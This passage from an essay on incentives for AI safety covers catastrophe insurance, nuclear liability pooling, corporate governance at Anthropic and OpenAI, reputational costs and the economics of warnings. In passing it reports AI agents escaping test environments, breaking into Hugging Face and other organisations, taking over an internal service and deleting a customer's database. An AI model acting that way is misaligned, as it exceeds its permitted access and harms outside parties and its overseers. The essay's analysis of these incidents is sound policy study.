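He recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer and could not use a captive insurer (one it owns). Insurers told him they would charge roughly 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects the market to fail somewhat above $500 million. He therefore argues that governments should encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't.

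A policy of that size would do little to make the developer in the example take the $3 billion precaution. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would save only $10 million a year if the chance of disaster fell from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so it would have no reason to insist on it. The insurer might well insist on cheap precautions that developers had neglected, such as an alarm when agents leave their test environment. It would have less reason to insist on costly ones, such as holding back a profitable model for six months, because the policy caps its losses just as bankruptcy caps the developer's.

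### How the nuclear industry shares its losses

American insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they would not offer enough cover for nuclear power stations and electricity companies would not build them without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It has amended the law several times since, and compensation for an accident at a large reactor now comes in layers:

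- The operator has to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site, which it buys from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers.
- If that runs out, the operators of all the country's large reactors have to contribute, wherever the accident happened. They owe up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion.
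- Above that total of roughly $15.5 billion, the industry owes nothing more (apart from a small surcharge for legal costs). Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it has not set any money aside.

The law also makes claims simpler. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault, and after a serious accident the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. When part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers soon paid living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually spent about $70 million on claims and legal costs.

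American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect power stations and adjust premiums based on what they find. The second layer should also lead operators to police one another, because each would have to help pay for an accident at any other's reactor. But they pay only after an accident, and Trout notes that they didn't set up an effective body to regulate themselves until Three Mile Island frightened them.

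The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nuclear industry body, gained real influence over companies. After managers at one company ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the chief executive's departure, according to Trout (2024) in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Trout proposes a similar system for AI. Developers alone would be liable for the most serious AI accidents, their liability would be strict, and they would have to buy insurance up to a legal limit.

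No-fault compensation would work as well for AI as for nuclear reactors, once it was clear whose model caused the damage. So would insurance from a pool shared by several companies. Raising as much money would be much harder, because the United States has dozens of reactors but only a handful of leading AI developers. If six developers each contributed $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $2.5 billion, which the richest could afford. To cover a $1 trillion disaster, each would have to promise about $167 billion.

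The limit on liability also helps the industry more than it may seem. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Japanese operator paid more than 11 trillion yen (roughly $70 billion) in compensation, and it survived only because the government lent it the money. Compensation for an American accident on that scale would be more than four times the money available under Price-Anderson.

Trout defends a limit for AI because unlimited liability would make premiums unaffordable. He also thinks raising the limit far above about $200 billion would make companies do less AI work rather than do it more safely. That is true only if the worthwhile precautions are fairly cheap. With full insurance up to $200 billion, the developer in the example would save only $1 billion a year by taking the $3 billion precaution, so it still wouldn't take it.

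Some people in the industry want the government to cover losses above whatever private insurers can pay. This would help victims, but a free guarantee would give developers even less reason to be careful. The American programme that backs terrorism insurance collects money from insurers only after an attack and at roughly flat rates, and Trout cites evidence that it has encouraged more risk-taking by insurers than similar programmes abroad have. A government could avoid this by charging developers in advance according to their risk, as Trout has proposed doing through a fee on large training runs.

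### Disasters that leave no court

All these schemes depend on somebody surviving to make a claim and somebody else surviving to pay it. If the disaster in the example killed everyone, the harm would be far greater than $1 trillion, but the developer's expected damages would fall from $1 billion a year to nothing. An insurer could sell cover against human extinction for a few dollars because it would never have to pay a claim. A disaster that left survivors could have the same effect. If a group used AI to seize control of a country, it would also control the courts where its victims might sue.

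If AI caused human extinction, the developer's staff would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But they may weigh the fame and fortune they could gain mainly against their own lives and those of people close to them, while billions of others bear the same risk with much less to gain. Trout suggests that preventing smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely if the two have similar causes, and Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses depends on the same connection. Neither approach would help if the first serious failure caused extinction.

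Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, has described a scheme he calls "apocalypse insurance". Unlike ordinary insurance, it would pay out before any disaster. A developer would immediately pay everyone it put at risk, and would pay more if it behaved more recklessly. Soares presents this as a matter of property rights. A company that wants to gamble with other people's lives should have to buy their agreement, just as a factory that fills a neighbour's air with lead dust should have to pay for the damage. If the risk is small and the profits are large, he argues, the company can offer a price that leaves everyone better off.

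Setting that price would be extremely hard. Suppose the payment values each life at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure American regulators typically use. If AI development had a 1 in 1 million chance each year of killing everyone, the industry would owe each person $1 a year, or about $8 billion in all, which the leading companies could easily pay. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over three decades. Even the lower figure is about 0.35 percent a year. The industry would then owe each person about $3,500 a year, or nearly $30 trillion in all, about a quarter of the world's annual output.

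No accident records can show which estimate is closer, so whoever chose the probability would in effect decide whether AI development could continue. Soares adds that people not yet born would lose their chance to live, and nobody can negotiate on their behalf. Developers might want to borrow against the enormous wealth they expect AI to create, but he doubts that it is theirs to pledge, because another company might have created it a little later and more safely.

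The comparison with a voluntary trade also fails when someone refuses. A person can turn down a neighbour's offer for their house, but nobody can opt out of human extinction. If development required everyone's consent, one person could block a project that everyone else wanted. If it didn't, the payment would be compensation for a risk that some people never agreed to take.

Soares does not expect any government to adopt the scheme. He offers it to show that someone who believes in free markets can consistently object to how companies develop AI today. In practice he wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt and enforce it, because he thinks only they have the power to do so.

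## Do boards, charters and reputation restrain the people in charge?

Companies pay the damages and insurance premiums, but a few directors and executives decide how much risk those companies take. They share in the profit if a risky decision makes money, but if it ends in disaster, their personal losses depend on company law, any extra rules their company has adopted, and how much they and their customers care about its reputation.

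### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Delaware directors have a duty of care, to make informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests first. In 1996 a Delaware court added a duty of oversight in a case about Caremark, a health-care company. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and they must use it.

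Shareholders rarely win these Caremark claims. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that directors are liable only if they completely failed to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. A bad system isn't enough to make directors liable, because shareholders have to prove bad faith.

A few claims have got further since 2019. Blue Bell, a Texan ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing it, so the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case go ahead. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

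Russian spies hid malicious code in software made by SolarWinds and used it to break into American government agencies, a breach that became public in 2020. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company's board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because the board had assigned cybersecurity oversight to committees, even if they did it poorly, and hadn't knowingly let the company break the law.

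Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. The new state laws on frontier AI may therefore matter more to directors than their small fines suggest, because a board that knowingly lets its company hide a reportable incident is letting it break the law.

OpenAI's directors would have a good defence to a Caremark claim over the Hugging Face break-in, because they had a safety committee and nothing published so far shows that the warnings of May and June reached them. Awkwardly, as long as some reporting system exists, the rule leaves directors who never hear of a problem safer than directors who hear of it and do nothing.

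Even a strong claim would not have helped Hugging Face, because directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. An outsider usually can't sue over them, and when a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, the company gets the money. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should also consider how their decisions harmed other companies in which its shareholders owned stock. The Delaware court disagreed because directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company, and someone who owns no shares has an even weaker case.

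Bankruptcy is a partial exception. If a disaster bankrupted a developer, a trustee could sue its directors on behalf of the creditors, who would include the victims. But the victims could collect no more than the directors' own wealth and insurance, which would be tiny compared with the loss.

### Why directors rarely pay

Since 1986, Delaware has let a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and nearly every large company has such a clause. If a board approved the release of a model after skimming a safety report that would have alarmed any careful reader, the shareholders could not collect damages from the directors. They might collect if the directors had read, understood and deliberately ignored the report, because the clause cannot excuse bad faith.

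Companies also buy insurance for their directors. Delaware does not let a company reimburse its directors for settling a suit brought on the company's behalf, but it does let the company buy insurance that covers the settlement. These policies usually stop paying once a court has found deliberate wrongdoing, which gives both sides a reason to settle first. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (those who aren't also managers) of American public companies had paid any of their own money.

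Executives have somewhat less protection than directors. A Delaware court held in 2023 that executives also have a duty of oversight. Outsiders can sue executives over their own wrongdoing, as Florida is trying to do with Altman.

### The Fukushima executives

In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives of TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, to pay about 13 trillion yen (nearly $100 billion at the time). It was the largest award against executives anywhere, but it was later overturned. Shareholders had sued on TEPCO's behalf, so the money would have gone to the company and not directly to the people who lost their homes. The four men could have paid only a small fraction of it.

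The case depended on what they should have foreseen. In 2002 a government panel had warned that a very large earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. In 2008, engineers calculated from that warning that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for more research and built no new defences in the meantime. The district court held that the warning was credible enough to require action, and that making the main buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster.

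The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. It found the 2002 assessment too uncertain to oblige the executives to shut the plant down while the company built defences. Three months earlier, Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges.

The two rulings differ partly because the judges had different precautions in mind. A doubtful warning may be enough to require watertight doors but not the closure of a power station. American courts don't have to follow this reasoning, but an AI developer's directors could use it. What OpenAI's staff saw in May probably justified an alarm for agents that reach the internet, but less clearly justified abandoning the test. If the only evidence is experts' disagreement about whether advanced AI might kill everyone, few judges would say a director had a duty to stop training models. Under the High Court's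 approach, executives are therefore least likely to be liable for failing to take the most expensive precautions, even when the possible harm is greatest.

### Who can enforce a company's mission?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company work for the shareholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

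The public cannot sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million of its shares. At Anthropic's November value of around $1.5 trillion, a 2 percent stake would be worth about $30 billion, so a listing would make it much easier to qualify. A wealthy campaigner could then buy enough shares to sue, as could an investor who thought the company was wasting money on safety.

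Either would probably lose. The law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would have made it. This legal form lets directors choose safety over profit without breaking their duty to shareholders, but it rarely forces them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares, but investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

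A state attorney general can sue to make a charity follow its mission. OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say when it reorganised in 2025. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but according to the Delaware Attorney General (2025), it dropped that plan after the two attorneys general intervened. No attorney general supervises Anthropic in the same way.

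### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body power over the board, so that people without a financial stake can protect the company's mission. At Anthropic, this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and says the arrangements keep them from having a financial interest in the company. At OpenAI, it is the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that once controlled all of OpenAI and still owns a stake worth close to $200 billion.

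| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's board? | The trust elects a majority and can remove them. The founders have the deciding vote on the rest. | The Foundation appoints every director and can remove them. |
| What can it block? | It acts through the directors it elects. | It can halt the release of a model, and it can veto a sale of the company, a change of mission or new shares that dilute its control. |
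| Who can change the arrangement? | The founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. | The Foundation's own board, after warning California's attorney general. |
| How has it used its power? | It has elected directors. | Its safety committee has formally asked for two delays. |

Anthropic has five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's shares let it elect most of the board. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors it elects could. A single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so four of them can outvote every other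 shareholder on those matters.

The rules for changing the trust matter most, because the trust is of little use if the people it supervises can remove it. Under the original 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's earlier charter, found that some changes also needed the support of 75 percent of the board, which would have protected the trust once it had chosen most of the directors. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees get their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so they might vote with the public in mind, but they also work for the founders.

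Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the trust becomes the most powerful body in the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. For now, Anthropic is exempt from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent committee to nominate directors, because the trust controls the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

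OpenAI's arrangement is simpler and stronger on paper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that, on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its control, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

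The weakness is that the Foundation largely supervises itself. The Not For Private Gain (2026) campaign found in September that every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Lawyers from LASST, which sued OpenAI later that month, helped write the campaign's assessment, so it is not a neutral source. But the overlap is a matter of record, and OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a director of the Foundation, which decides whether he keeps his seat on the company's board.

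OpenAI had promised that by late October the OpenAI Foundation's board would have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who would be that second director if he stays off the company's board.

### How the guardians have used their power

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that such a committee can restrain an AI developer, although the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

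The committee's part in the Hugging Face break-in is also unknown. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs beforehand. The committee's right to approve decisions comes from a contract that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't tell whether that right covers internal tests of a model that the company never planned to release. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has any staff of its own. At the trial, the nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor, was asked whether the nonprofit employed people to work on AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

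Anthropic's trust has elected directors, but nobody has reported it removing one or stopping a decision. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, pointed out that another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which by his count left the board evenly split between the trust's appointees and other directors. He also found that the trust was down to three members, who had experience in global health, national security and economics, and that none specialized in keeping AI systems under control. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

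The most forceful use of such powers came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter argue that the four directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

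Fried and Reiter compare the episode with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end a licence to sell the ice cream in Israel. Unilever faced boycotts, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to the business, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

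Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because the trustees know they can lose their power and so will avoid going too far. He is probably right that this makes the arrangement more stable. But trustees who back down whenever a decision would cost the company a lot can't do much about the most serious risks, since the precautions against them are often expensive. Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from only three companies, and the OpenAI case may mainly show that a board needs to explain its decisions. The directors who dismissed Altman said he had not been "consistently candid" and gave employees few details.

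### The promise to pause

A developer can drop a safety commitment it set for itself, as Anthropic did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time, regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with one without that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that the science of testing models was less clear-cut than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It now separates the precautions it will take by itself from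 those it thinks the whole industry should take, and publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Critics reply that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was becoming likely to matter. Competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen the new policy in advance, told TIME that the change suggested methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. On its website, Anthropic says it "updated" the policy to reflect its current understanding of AI, but does not mention dropping the promise.

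Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But any developer could make the same argument at any time, so outsiders can't rely on such promises. Under the policy's terms, the board could change it after consulting the trust, and no user, neighbour or government had a right to object. Anthropic says the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until two months later, but there is no sign that they have tried to restore the promise.

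### What a bad reputation costs

A company that breaks a promise may still lose money if people stop trusting it. Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, has spent much of his career measuring this loss. He starts with the fall in a company's market value when news of misconduct comes out. He then subtracts the fines and damages investors expect and, in fraud cases, the part of the fall that corrects a false share price. The remainder is the business the company expects to lose because others trust it less.

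In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for publishing misleading accounts. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, and the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times as large as all those penalties combined. For every $100 million by which a typical company had inflated its value, it lost that $100 million when the truth came out, about $36 million more in expected legal penalties, and another $271 million from damage to its reputation.

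Companies that polluted, by contrast, lost little or nothing in reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005), examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and found that share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties could explain.

The likely reason is that fraud hurts people who do business with the company. Misled investors demand a higher return before they lend to it again, and suppliers ask for payment in advance. People downstream of a polluting factory usually have no business to take elsewhere, and the factory's customers still get the product they paid for. A British study supports this explanation. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that financial firms lost almost nine times as much in market value as they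 paid in penalties, but only when they had wronged customers or investors.

### AI companies after the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face was in much the same position as someone living downstream of a factory. The break-in did not affect how well ChatGPT worked, so its users had little practical reason to leave. The user figures seem consistent with this. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published two months after the break-in became public, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

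Investors also stayed with the industry. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and OpenAI $852 billion, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations during tests, but by November its value had risen by more than half, to around $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the quarter when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he attributes this mainly to the quality of the two companies' models. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent that quarter.

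These figures don't rule out a loss, since both companies might have grown faster without the incidents. Karpoff's method can't be applied to OpenAI because its shares aren't publicly traded. But demand for better models outweighed any loss.

Reputation should restrain developers more when an AI product hurts its own users. A business whose coding agent deletes its database can quickly switch to a competitor, and parents who read about the Raine case can keep their children off ChatGPT. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix these problems first, and much less reason to prevent harm to strangers, even when it is more serious.

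Safety scorecards are meant to give customers and investors something to act on. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades around D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. Customers had no A-rated developer to choose, and the gap between a C+ and a C is too small to influence many purchases. The scorecard is probably more useful to journalists and legislators, who can ask a company why it got a D.

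In November 2026, critics tried to damage Anthropic's reputation with a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped promise to pause. Signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

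The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Three weeks before it, the Standard had reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Anthropic achieved roughly that. Investors may have thought the signers were wrong, or that being unsafe would not reduce the company's profits. The signers also had different aims, since they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

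The statement could unintentionally discourage other companies from making promises, if critics mainly punish broken ones. Anthropic is an easy target because it promised to pause and advertises its concern for safety. A developer that never made that promise can't be accused of breaking it.

### One industry, one reputation

The public may not distinguish between developers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's model "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", even if its own models were not at fault (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

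When companies share a reputation, each has a reason to let the others protect it. Suppose a serious incident at any one of six developers would cost each of them $20 billion in lost business and tougher rules. One developer could spend $500 million on a precaution that makes it one percentage point less likely to cause such an incident. The precaution would save the industry $1.2 billion on average, but the developer that paid for it would save only $200 million, so it has a financial reason to skip it.

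American chemical manufacturers tried to regulate themselves after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. They set up a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow a code of good practice. For years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. Careless firms could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

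The nuclear industry regulated itself better than the chemical industry did under Responsible Care, because its institute inspected power stations and could take its findings to a company's board and regulator. The "morally binding" accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 looks more like Responsible Care, although it calls for outside auditors. Careful companies will benefit from the accord only if someone exposes those that are not.

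### The case for shaming AI developers

Some campaigners who want AI development to stop think people should view a job at a leading developer much as many now view one at a tobacco company. Their argument fits Karpoff's results quite well. If reputation works through the people a company deals with, employees may matter more than customers, because developers depend on a small number of highly skilled people who can easily find other work. Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees, and Mowshowitz notes that it took in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. Losing a few dozen good researchers might hurt it more than a petition with a thousand signatures.

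The experience of other industries suggests that stigma raises a company's costs without driving it out of business. In *The Price of Sin*, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2009) found that pension funds and universities tend to avoid shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Other investors bought the shares, but the companies had to offer them a higher return, roughly 3 percent a year more than similar shares earned.

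Stigma may have more effect on politicians. In a 2013 study of the campaign against fossil fuels, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University reviewed earlier campaigns to get investors to sell their shares in industries such as tobacco. The sales themselves did little damage, but almost every campaign led to restrictive new laws. This suggests that people who want AI regulation could benefit from stigmatizing the industry.

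Critics worry that shame would change who works at AI companies. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber (2020) combined laboratory experiments with Swiss employment records and found that jobs people considered immoral paid more and attracted those who minded immoral behaviour least. If the same happened in AI, shame would drive away the researchers most likely to object to a dangerous release. OpenAI has already dismissed three of its safety researchers.

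Shaming people can also make them more defiant. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) that shaming works best when it condemns the act but lets the offender regain acceptance. People who expect condemnation whatever they do tend to seek out others who share their views. By this reasoning, critics should shame a developer for a particular decision, such as resuming a test after agents had taken over an internal service, and credit it when it behaves well. This approach would not satisfy campaigners who think building the technology is itself the offence.

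Employees who feel strongly will not always push for caution. When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, they were defending a chief executive against a board that had been trying to restrain him.

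## Does it pay to warn early, or to stop when warned?

The employees who defended Altman in 2023 spoke together, which protected each of them. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous often has to speak first and alone, about a disaster that will probably never happen.

### The odds against a lone warner

Suppose an engineer believes there is a chance *p* of a disaster, and that a public warning would avert it with probability *h*. If the disaster happens anyway, the engineer gains a reputation for foresight worth *R*. If it doesn't, the engineer seems to have been wrong, at a cost of *C*. After the warning, the chance of disaster is *p*(1 − *h*), so warning pays only if:

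*p*(1 − *h*)*R* > [1 − *p*(1 − *h*)]*C*

The table shows how large the reward has to be.

| Chance that the warning averts the disaster | If the disaster has a 5 percent chance, *R* must exceed | If it has a 50 percent chance, *R* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 19*C* | *C* |
| 50 percent | 39*C* | 3*C* |
| 90 percent | 199*C* | 19*C* |

A warning that prevents harm also prevents the evidence that it was needed. If it halves a 5 percent chance of a $10 billion loss, it saves other people $250 million on average, but it also halves the chance that the engineer will be proved right. If someone at OpenAI had stopped the tests in May, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face in July, and colleagues might remember that person mainly for cancelling a useful experiment.

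If the disaster kills everyone, *R* is zero, because nobody is left to admit that the engineer was right. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University made a similar point about climate change. Rode said in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure".

The formula leaves out conscience, which leads some people to warn even when it is against their own interest. It also leaves out the credit a person might get for a warning if everyone can see that there was a near miss.

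### The *Crying wolf* experiments

In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they fear blame if nothing happens.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half of them would have to warn under their own names, and the other half could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame differed more, at 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

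Another study compared a storm that had a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99 percent chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when warning about the unlikely storm than about the likely one. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity for both storms.

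The researchers found the same pattern among people whose warnings matter more. They asked 498 elected local officials in the United States about threats to their town's revenue, and the officials had a stronger preference for anonymity when the threat was large but unlikely. They also surveyed 500 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, who worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely, severe risk than a likely, moderate one, even though the study described the two as equally important to prepare for.

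The fear is justified, because participants thought worse of a decision to warn if the danger never materialised. So did a sample of judges and lawyers, even though their job includes judging decisions by what people knew at the time.

The choices were hypothetical, and the effects were moderate. In the virus study, both averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so people leaned towards warning even under their own names. A real employee with a mortgage and unvested shares may be less willing to warn.

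The researchers' main proposed remedy is anonymity. An institution could check the experts' qualifications and publish their estimates and evidence without naming them. Organisations could also regularly ask experts to list risks, so that raising one would be routine. Participants were more willing to warn when others had already done so, which is a reason for open letters with many signatures.

It also helps to state how likely the disaster is. Participants trusted a warner more after a false alarm if the warner had said at the start that the disaster was unlikely. Similarly, people are more likely to trust and follow warnings about snow and icy roads that include a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

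### Voters and disasters that did not happen

Officials who act on a warning can expect little credit from voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but on average they did not respond to spending on preparation.

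Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

They suggest several explanations, including short-sightedness, but their own $7 estimate counts against short-sightedness because much of the benefit arrives before the next election. It seems more likely that voters can't see the damage that preparation prevented. Relief also comes mostly as direct payments to individuals, while preparation mostly pays for things communities share, such as flood defences. Personal experience doesn't seem to help much either, since people in fire-prone parts of northern California and on hurricane coasts are no more willing than other Americans to support spending on preparation.

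A government that delayed a dangerous AI model would face the same problem. Voters would notice the lost products and jobs but could never be sure the delay had prevented anything.

### Keeping score

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks audiences are at fault. If a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Yet people treat a single false alarm as a disgrace. Grace proposes that they instead keep detailed records of each person's or movement's predictions and score them properly.

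One year without a disaster is weak evidence against a warning of a 5 percent risk for that year. A listener who began by thinking it equally likely that the warner was right and that there was no danger should still give the warner a 49 percent chance of having been right. A long record is much more informative. Someone who has given 100 separate warnings of a 5 percent risk should have seen about five disasters. If there have been none, the warner has almost certainly been exaggerating, because accurate estimates would produce that result less than 1 percent of the time.

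Nobody will ever have a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. A warner could build a record from smaller events, for example by predicting whether an AI agent would break into an outside company within a year. That would at least expose people who are always alarmed or never alarmed, although skill at predicting break-ins may not carry over to predicting extinction. Scoring warners also conflicts with anonymity unless an institution keeps a secret record for each one.

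Even a perfect scoring system wouldn't make everyone respond. The shepherd may think his flock is worth 100 false alarms, while the neighbours who have to run up the hill may think it is worth ten.

### Warnings that nobody believes

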